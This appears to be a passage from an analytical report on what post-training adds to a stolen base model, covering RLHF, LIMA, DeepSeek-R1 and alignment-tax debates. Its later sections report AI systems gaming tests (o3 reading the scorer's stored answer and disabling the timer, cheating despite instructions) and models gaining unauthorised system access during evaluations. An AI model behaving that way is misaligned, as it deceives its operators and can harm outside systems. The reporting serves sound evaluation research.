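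The gap between base and post-trained models can be large when a task demands an explanation. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which covers literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave the base version of DeepSeek V3 2.7% of the available marks and the base version of Ministral 3 14B 2.5%. Both scored far below their post-trained versions. These scores are weak evidence of how much the base models know about language, because their answers rarely contained the analysis that the questions asked for, and the researchers used different prompts and length limits for base and post-trained models. The result is better evidence of what a thief gets from a base model with little effort than of what the model could do with a good prompt.

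Rigid tests can also underrate the post-trained model. RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a narrower set of outputs, which may not include the answers a test scores. Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than the base models to continue with a gendered word, which left few gendered completions to measure.

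### Truthfulness and calibration

Human feedback doesn't make every model more truthful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference comparisons and tested them after each stage. The models' average error rate in recognising immoral actions fell from 57% to about 40%. However, their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, also fell, by 25% on average. Their rate of agreement with stereotyped statements about social groups rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, perhaps because training for helpfulness had made them agree with whatever the user said. Most of the loss in truthfulness and the increase in bias came from the supervised step, before any reinforcement learning.

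Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores in large models, and more so as size increased. InstructGPT also improved, except for its smallest version, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. On truthfulness, this is direct evidence against Li and colleagues' expectation that larger models will show trends similar to those they found. The results for large models are more relevant here because the thief has a frontier model. But Li and colleagues do show that careless instruction tuning can make a model worse. Their supervised step trained the models on whichever of two machine-written answers a rater had preferred, even if both were poor.

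Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% probability to each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4 on part of a multiple-choice knowledge test. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training. The post-trained model's probabilities would therefore be less useful to someone who wants to run it on thousands of problems and check only the doubtful answers.

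This loss of calibration isn't universal. *SuperHF* (2023) measured calibration as the mean squared distance from a perfect curve. RLHF on the base model LLaMA reduced the error from 0.0212 to 0.0162. On an instruction-tuned model, RLHF worsened calibration, leaving an error of 0.0102, while the paper's own training method reduced the error to 0.0050. So the loss seems to depend on the starting model and the training method. These tests also cover only the model's internal probabilities, not the confidence it expresses in words, which is what most users see.

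### Helpful-only models

Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the one to avoid. The researchers could then train one assistant on both kinds of data and another on the helpfulness data alone.

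The helpful-only assistant was much easier to persuade to behave harmfully. The assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much less harmful and still very helpful, but training it took some work. A preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data scored far below chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request is usually also the most harmful. In an earlier version of the project, many assistants had learned to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers think they had trained too hard on harmlessness, which a model can achieve by refusing requests, and not hard enough on helpfulness. They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

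A thief who starts from a base checkpoint and skips refusal training does not have to manage this conflict. The thief needs only helpfulness data, and Anthropic has published its own.

### Does this count as a negative alignment tax?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from the company AE Studio, uses RLHF as its main example. It argues that RLHF makes models more useful as well as less toxic and dangerous, and that the leading companies adopted it because they would have fallen behind without it. If alignment always made models less useful, GPT-4 would have been less useful than its base model, but it was plainly more useful. The post also reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers working on grants. About 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing AI capabilities are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment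 work that might also advance capabilities. The survey recorded researchers' opinions about the trade-off and did not measure the trade-off itself.

Several commenters objected that the example depends on a loose use of "alignment". One pointed out that a company could tell its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, which would probably make the model more capable. On this view, the part of RLHF that trains for helpfulness has no negative tax because it is product improvement, and the part that trains for harmlessness still has an ordinary positive tax. AE Studio's reply conceded that it may be too simple to assign a negative tax to a whole technique when a small change in how people use it could produce a misaligned model.

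Another reader wrote that "useful" and "aligned" are nearly the same measurement here, because a model that ignores instructions is neither. The reader suggested that with a positive alignment tax, the base model would sometimes write professional code with a deliberately hidden backdoor, while the RLHF model would reliably write clumsy code without one. The InstructGPT and GPT-4 comparisons don't test for that.

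In *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a forum user called tailcalled argues that RLHF is harmful because it is useful. It gets companies to build and sell more AI, and because people reward actions that look good to them, it also hides the failures that alignment researchers need to see. Tailcalled says, for example, that RLHF can train a model to detect spambots but can more easily train a better spambot. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* makes a milder complaint, that RLHF has undergone a "capabilities capture" in which its effect on capability has become more prominent than its effect on safety.

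Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the field needed a basic solution like RLHF before it could work productively on harder problems. His argument is compatible with much of the criticism of RLHF, since a basic solution can leave the harder problems unsolved.

AE Studio has also looked for better examples than RLHF. One commenter argued that any agent pursuing goal A must do worse at A if it also has to serve goal B. Rosenblatt, the company's chief executive, answered that this is a reason to build other people's interests into the agent's own goals from the start. Such an agent would be a different kind of system from the ones in these experiments. A later post, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, lists research in which alignment methods improved results. One method trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together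 and beat other methods on all three. But a method shows a negative tax only if it beats the unaligned model, not just other alignment methods.

Most of this dispute is about whether RLHF deserves credit as safety work. Someone assessing a theft does not need to settle that question, because both sides agree that RLHF makes a model more useful. But the critics' point about hidden failures also applies to theft, because a thief who repeats RLHF gets a model whose faults are harder to see and has less chance than the developer of finding them.

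### How little training is enough?

Even if a base model needs instruction tuning, the tuning might take so little work that it hardly slows a thief down. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence for this. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves.

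On 300 new prompts, raters preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no clear difference, in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. The researchers checked 50 answers by hand and rated half as excellent and six as failures. Thirteen training examples that refused or partly refused a request were enough for LIMA to respond safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

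Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their follow-up tests on a smaller model are consistent with this. Adding more examples of the same kind improved the model little, while filtering the examples for quality raised its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

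This takes very little computation. LIMA's training data contained about 750,000 tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, even fifteen passes through the data would take about 0.05 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT needed 4.9 petaflop/s-days for instruction tuning and 60 for RLHF, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A thief with GPT-3's base weights could have repeated both stages with less than 2% of the computation used in pretraining. That figure excludes failed experiments and the cost of the human data. Ouyang and colleagues put the combined cost of the data and computation at only a fraction of GPT-3's cost.

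Consistent with the hypothesis, Bai and colleagues had found that for much of RLHF training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. This is expected if training changes the model only slightly. A small change of size δ moves the reward in proportion to δ, while KL grows with δ², so its square root also grows with δ. They tentatively suggest that in this range RLHF directs the model towards part of its existing behaviour rather than teaching it new skills, although they admit the distinction may not be well defined.

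They also note that the same curve resembles the result of drawing many answers from the original model and keeping the best. Choosing the best of N answers corresponds to a KL distance of roughly log N, so a distance of 5 would take about 150 answers. A thief who relies on selection would have to generate that many for every question, whereas training is done once.

### What the superficial view leaves out

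Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put a number on how much has to be added to a base model. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the required score when it can use the model. The program might contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers tried many programs and reported the shortest that worked.

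Without help, the open base models in the study solved between 3% and 30% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3's score to 72%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

In the same paper, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured what full post-training adds. The best mathematics score they could get from the pretrained version of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 was 58%, which required a program of about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 83%, and its score barely changed with programs longer than about a kilobyte. On instruction following, the best scores were 50% for the pretrained version and 71% for the post-trained one. The researchers interpret this as pretraining making good performance possible and post-training making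 it easy to reach. They warn that developers had included training data for both tests in the models' post-training, which explains part of the improvement.

Length is also a poor guide to how hard a program is to find. The researchers count the bits of the final program but not the work of searching for it, which often meant training on a full dataset and trying many settings. For a thief, that search takes most of the effort.

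Other work finds that some parts of alignment are more superficial than others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of an aligned model's behaviour researchers could reproduce by changing only the last step, where the network turns its internal state into words. This was enough for safe and non-toxic answers, but it left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that knowledge can be easy to reach even if this method can't reach it, and that other short programs do much better on the same mathematics problems. That seems a fair criticism of using the method to define "superficial". Even so, the gap between safe answers and correct ones suggests that safe behaviour, which a thief doesn't want, is also the easiest part of alignment to produce.

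*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but reports that reasoning may not be so superficial. Nathan Lambert goes further in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and calls the hypothesis wrong. Lambert agrees that the base model determines most of what the final model can become, but disagrees about how much work it takes to bring that out. Lambert thinks LIMA reflects a period when academic post-training was mostly about style.

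LIMA's results support a middle position. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's in 57% of comparisons, but the two had different base models, so post-training can't account for the whole difference. LIMA used few training examples, but they required skilled people, and Zhou and colleagues describe the writing as laborious. Preference data also tends to be better when it compares answers from the model being trained. Bai and colleagues updated their assistant about once a week and had workers compare its newest answers. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, raters clearly preferred the model trained on a mixture that included these fresher comparisons. A thief can copy old preference data in minutes but has to collect fresh comparisons over weeks.

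Instruction tuning is necessary, but a basic version is cheap and would probably take a competent group only days. To measure what a basic version would lack in a particular case, a developer could try the thief's options on its own copy of the checkpoint: first a good prompt with examples, then tuning on about a thousand well-chosen responses, then the best public post-training data. It could then compare each result with the finished model on the work the thief is likely to want. Only the remaining gap could represent months of the developer's work that the thief would have to repeat.

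## Measuring what reinforcement learning on reasoning adds

A thief who gives a stolen base model basic instruction tuning gets an assistant that replies to requests but is still poor at long problems. Developers now address this weakness mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in unusual detail. It also reports applying the method to a base model with no instruction tuning, which makes the method's effect easier to separate from that of the other stages.

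### The training loop

Each round starts with a batch of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. An automatic check gives each solution a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the adjusted model starts on the next batch. The reward depends only on the answer, so any reasoning that precedes a correct answer becomes more likely, including wrong or pointless steps.

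DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. In a group of G attempts, the one with reward r_i gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at repairing a failing program and only one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If three attempts had passed, each would have scored only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

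The base model therefore needs some ability to begin with. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 15% of these groups of 16 will contain a success, but if it solves the problem once in ten thousand attempts, only about 0.16% will. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the company's main mathematics test, and only models with 32 billion parameters or more made substantial gains. A thief with a frontier base checkpoint already has the initial ability that the smaller models lacked.

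The thief also needs problems to train the model on. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 problems from programming competitions, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to check them.

### What R1-Zero gained and what it lacked

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with this loop alone. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The solutions became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often, although the reward depended only on the answer and a basic format.

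Reinforcement learning on reasoning would add less for a thief than these figures suggest. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant the company had already made from the same base model, scored 39.2% on the same test, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists only 5,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one chip) for its post-training. A thief who did only that post-training would be about 40 points behind the finished R1, a smaller gap than the 62 points R1-Zero gained over its starting score.

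R1-Zero was also hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten in a readable style. It then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the model's scores after each step. In the table below, Aider tests editing of existing code, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, and ArenaHard uses another AI model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

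| Model | AIME 2024 | Aider | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| After the readable examples | 59.0% | 6.7% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 25.6% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 44.8% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 (after the second reinforcement learning) | 79.8% | 53.3% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

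R1-Zero was nearly as good as R1 at competition mathematics but much worse at editing someone's existing program. A thief who relied on reasoning reinforcement learning alone would have a model that does well on exams but badly at most paid work. The later steps also lowered some scores. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on graduate-level science questions and 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, while R1 scored 71.5% and 78.8%. Both scores dropped sharply after the fine-tuning on readable examples and only partly recovered with later training.

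The row for the 800,000 examples probably matters most for theft. According to the settings the paper reports, DeepSeek started this step from the base model again, so a model that had only imitated worked examples, with no reinforcement learning of its own, reached 78.1% on the AIME. DeepSeek did need reinforcement learning to produce the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples in that set, because it generated them with the model from the previous stage and kept the correct ones. Someone who steals the examples along with a base checkpoint could skip most of the reinforcement learning and still get most of its benefit in mathematics.

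### A small tax for readable reasoning

To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the question is in English and 950 of the 1,000 words of reasoning are English, the model gets 0.95 on top of its other rewards. Because this rewards something other than a correct answer, it could lower accuracy.

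DeepSeek tested the reward for consistent language on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's worked examples. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. Adding the reward kept the language consistent and mathematics scores about level, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

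This is an alignment tax in the ordinary sense, and it arose in a method meant mainly to raise capability. The tax was small, though DeepSeek measured it on a much smaller model than R1. A thief who wants only final answers could drop the language reward and perhaps gain a little accuracy, but one who needs to know why an answer is wrong, or whether the model cheated, would probably keep it.

### How much pretraining it replaces

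Most language models used to get about a hundred times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the reasoning methods developed around September 2024 let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

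The estimate implies that a thief who skips this training loses about as much performance as they would from a tenfold cut in pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, so a factor of ten is nearly a year and a half of growth. Epoch AI describes the tenfold figure as rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The figure also leaves out the experiments a developer needs before the final run.

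Higher running costs offset some of what a developer saves in training. Toby Ord argues in *How well does RL scale* that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, but that much of their improvement came from reasoning about thirty times as long. Whoever runs the model pays for the longer reasoning at every use. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning explains much of the gain but expects the burden to shrink, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. At first, the burden would still constrain a thief who is short of chips.

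Post-training also takes a larger share of compute than it used to. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and R1 combined, about 5% of what it had used for V3. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from December 2025, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. A single research experiment on these methods can now take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours. The upper figure is as much as the whole training run of R1-Zero, so a thief who has to find good settings by trial and error could use far more compute than the final run itself.

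Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for the best division of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used small chess-playing models because the search would take too much computation with large language models. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic analysis and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct line of play. From the results, they fitted a formula that predicts puzzle accuracy from model size and the computation used in each stage. According to the formula, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of total computation for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

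These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to frontier models, which are much larger and aren't built to play chess. A theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), predicts that the best share first rises with the total budget and then falls. In February 2026, Epoch AI still described the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin.

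In the chess experiments, models with better pretraining reached higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more data improved faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a thief who starts from a stolen base checkpoint will gain more from each hour of their own reinforcement learning.

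### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to use solutions it could already produce. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Training can make a model far better on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the base model averages 6% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, because 1 − 0.98^128 is about 0.92. Its pass@128 is therefore about 96%, while the trained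 model's stays at 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. They concluded that the training they studied narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and that the base model limits what the trained version can solve.

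A base model might guess the correct number if it gets enough attempts, so the researchers also read its reasoning. Among the hardest grade-school math problems that the base model solved, 24 out of 25 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming result, because code has to pass a set of tests.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found much the same in a small model. After training, the model solved 29 grade-school problems it had previously got wrong. When the researchers repeatedly sampled the version from before this training, it averaged 23.5% on a single attempt and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. They attribute most of the effect of short training to formatting, but found a modest real gain in reasoning with longer training.

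Other studies dispute the inference that Yue and colleagues drew from the totals. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in eight out of eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly proposes that learning hard problems expands the set of problems a model can solve, but that forgetting easier ones hides this gain in areas where training has gone on too long.

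Longer or more carefully staged training seems to help most where the base model is weakest. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model trained in stages on a family of artificial problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. The model eventually solved the whole family. The paper also cites ProRL, a study in which prolonged training extended a model's range on two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base version did badly on.

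However, a strategy that seems new may have come from earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to reason only forwards from the given facts, only backwards from the goal, or in both ways. During reinforcement learning on harder problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only ones at about 50%. The model trained on both strategies learned to pick the suitable one, but the others never learned the strategy missing from their examples.

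The chess experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Most of the evidence on language models comes from small models and school or competition mathematics, where the base model often has some chance of success. The training behind current frontier models runs longer and covers tasks with many steps. Epoch AI states that this training lets models do tasks that they previously couldn't do, however much computation they used when run. The base model therefore probably limits what reinforcement learning can achieve less at the frontier than in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

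### Why the first attempt matters to a thief

The dispute affects how much a thief could gain from a cheap imitation of this training. If the training mostly makes existing ability reliable, a short run should recover most of the benefit, and the choice of algorithm may not matter much, since Yue and colleagues found that six popular algorithms performed about the same. If long training on hard problems adds ability, a short run will leave the thief with a model that can't solve some problems the developer's model can, however many attempts it gets.

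In either case, a thief who skips the training has a model that is much worse on its first attempt. Making 128 attempts instead of one adds 127 times the computation of a single attempt, a tax of 12,700% in Leike's unit. The thief still has to find the right answer among them, and without an automatic test, choosing the most common answer won't help if the correct one turns up in only 2% of the attempts.

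Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a job has twenty steps, every step has to be right, and nobody checks the work until the end. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such jobs. At 98% per step, it finishes about 67%. Better reliability at single steps can therefore look like a new ability when a test scores only whole jobs.

A thief with a good automatic checker is in a better position and may even want to limit the training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are worthwhile because they can find rare correct solutions, so a model that loses those solutions becomes less useful for search even as its first-attempt score improves.

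Poor test settings can seriously distort the results. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens per solution. At that limit, its accuracy on AIME problems rose by 41.3 percentage points. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it scored 22.3 points below the original model because it had learned to stop early. An evaluator who tested a thief's likely training recipe only at the length used in training would badly overrate it. The prompt also matters. Worked examples help many base models but consistently made R1 worse, so each model needs to be tested with the kind of prompt that suits it.

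### Process supervision and the claim of a negative tax

The case for calling ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning alignment work is weak. It rewards answers that pass a check, so a model that cheats the check gets the same reward as one that does the task. This is especially dangerous when people rely on the model for research. If Yue and colleagues are right, the training does repair "misalignment" in the sense Chen and colleagues used for Codex, since the base model can solve the problem but usually doesn't. But by that standard, any training that makes a model use its existing skill would count as alignment, regardless of who does it or why.

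Process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. Five steps at 95% each give a score of 0.77, but if one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.16.

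The researchers then had a model based on GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick the best one. That solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems in their main test. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, process supervision reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

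Lightman and colleagues regard process supervision as safer than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, while outcome supervision can reward a right answer reached by wrong steps. Process supervision also performed better, so they wrote that it "incurs a negative alignment tax". The comparison is reasonable because a developer with no interest in alignment would probably use outcome supervision. The two reward models had different training data in the large experiment, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions. However, the researchers did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they were unsure whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

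DeepSeek tried process rewards in reinforcement learning and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step is correct without much human labour. A model trained against a learned judge of steps also finds ways to exploit it. DeepSeek found that the benefit during large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation, but still considered such judges good at ranking finished answers. OpenAI had tested that use, so the two reports don't contradict each other.

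More recent accounts describe the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as more informative than outcome rewards but harder to collect, and easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), still treats reliable step labels as the central problem and describes automatic substitutes. Some of these score a step by how it affects the final answer. This removes the need for human labels, but also the human approval of the reasoning that made process supervision attractive for alignment.

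### What alignment can fairly take credit for

R1's large gains in mathematics and programming came mainly from outcome rewards, and DeepSeek would have had the same commercial reasons to pursue them even if nobody had worried about AI safety. Crediting these gains to alignment just because they happen during post-training would make it true by definition that a thief needs alignment training to get a useful model. The gains show the value of post-training in general, and that a thief with a base checkpoint can't skip reinforcement learning on reasoning.

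Alignment with the operator more plausibly explains the improvement from R1-Zero to R1 in following instructions, where the score rose from 46.6% to 83.3%, and much of the improvement on open-ended requests. A thief would want to keep both improvements. The language reward, which slightly reduced programming accuracy, also counts as alignment with the operator.

To train for harmlessness, DeepSeek built a separate reward model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used its preference-based rewards, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. It kept this phase short because a model can learn to get higher scores from a reward model while getting worse at the task. In one of its tests, the helpfulness reward kept rising as performance on competitive programming fell. A thief repeating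 this training could omit the safety reward without changing the checks for mathematics and code.

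## Checking whether the model can be relied on to do research

Benchmarks in mathematics and programming have known answers, so a developer can see whether training worked. A thief who wants automated researchers will give the model questions that nobody has answered, and will then have to decide which of the model's reports to believe.

Suppose a state steals a model and runs a thousand copies of it to find cheaper ways of training a successor. One copy has to test whether a change to the training recipe lowers the successor's prediction error. Its work is useful only if it runs the comparison its operator asked for and reports the result, even when the change fails or the run crashes. If it makes up a result for a crashed run, or compares the new recipe with a badly tuned old one, the state wastes the chip time used for that experiment and for every later one that builds on it.

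Honest reporting and staying on task are therefore part of alignment with the operator, which a thief needs as much as the developer does.

### Failures that hurt the operator

A model that fakes results, sabotages code or lies about its progress hurts whoever runs it, including a thief. Flattery does too, because a researcher with a wrong hunch needs to hear that it is wrong. A model that helps with a weapon or a fraud hurts other people, so the thief can do without the refusals that prevent this, as long as removing them has no side effects.

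Users complain a lot about failures that harm the operator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 9% as flattery, and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people mostly post about damage to themselves, so the collection can't show how common these failures are compared with harm to others.

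Some failures would hurt a thief as well as others. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. A thief whose stolen model did something similar would risk exposing the theft.

Developers already run some alignment checks for their own protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review that the company held before staff could use an early version widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage Anthropic's internal systems. A thief who skips such a review saves a day but risks damage to their own systems.

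Such a review can also miss the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Anthropic later concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. A thief would also have to devise or steal such tests.

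### Cheating on AI research tasks in 2025

The first detailed evidence of models cheating on AI research came from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In tests before OpenAI released o3, an early version of the model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in at least 30% of runs, and on one of those problems it cheated in every run.

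In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which had already been calculated, and returned it. The program also switched off the setting that made the timer wait for the chip, so the routine seemed to run almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Since o3 evidently understood the task, this was misalignment rather than incompetence.

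The higher rate on RE-Bench may have causes other than the research itself. Those tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The tasks may also have been harder, and they used different software around the model.

Asking o3 not to cheat hardly helped. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both with the original prompt and when METR added "Please do not cheat". The figure was 70% when METR told it that researchers would use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease, and 95% when METR asked it to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so chance could explain the differences.

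Instructions not to cheat seem to work better on newer models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure.

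### What current cheating rates would cost a thief

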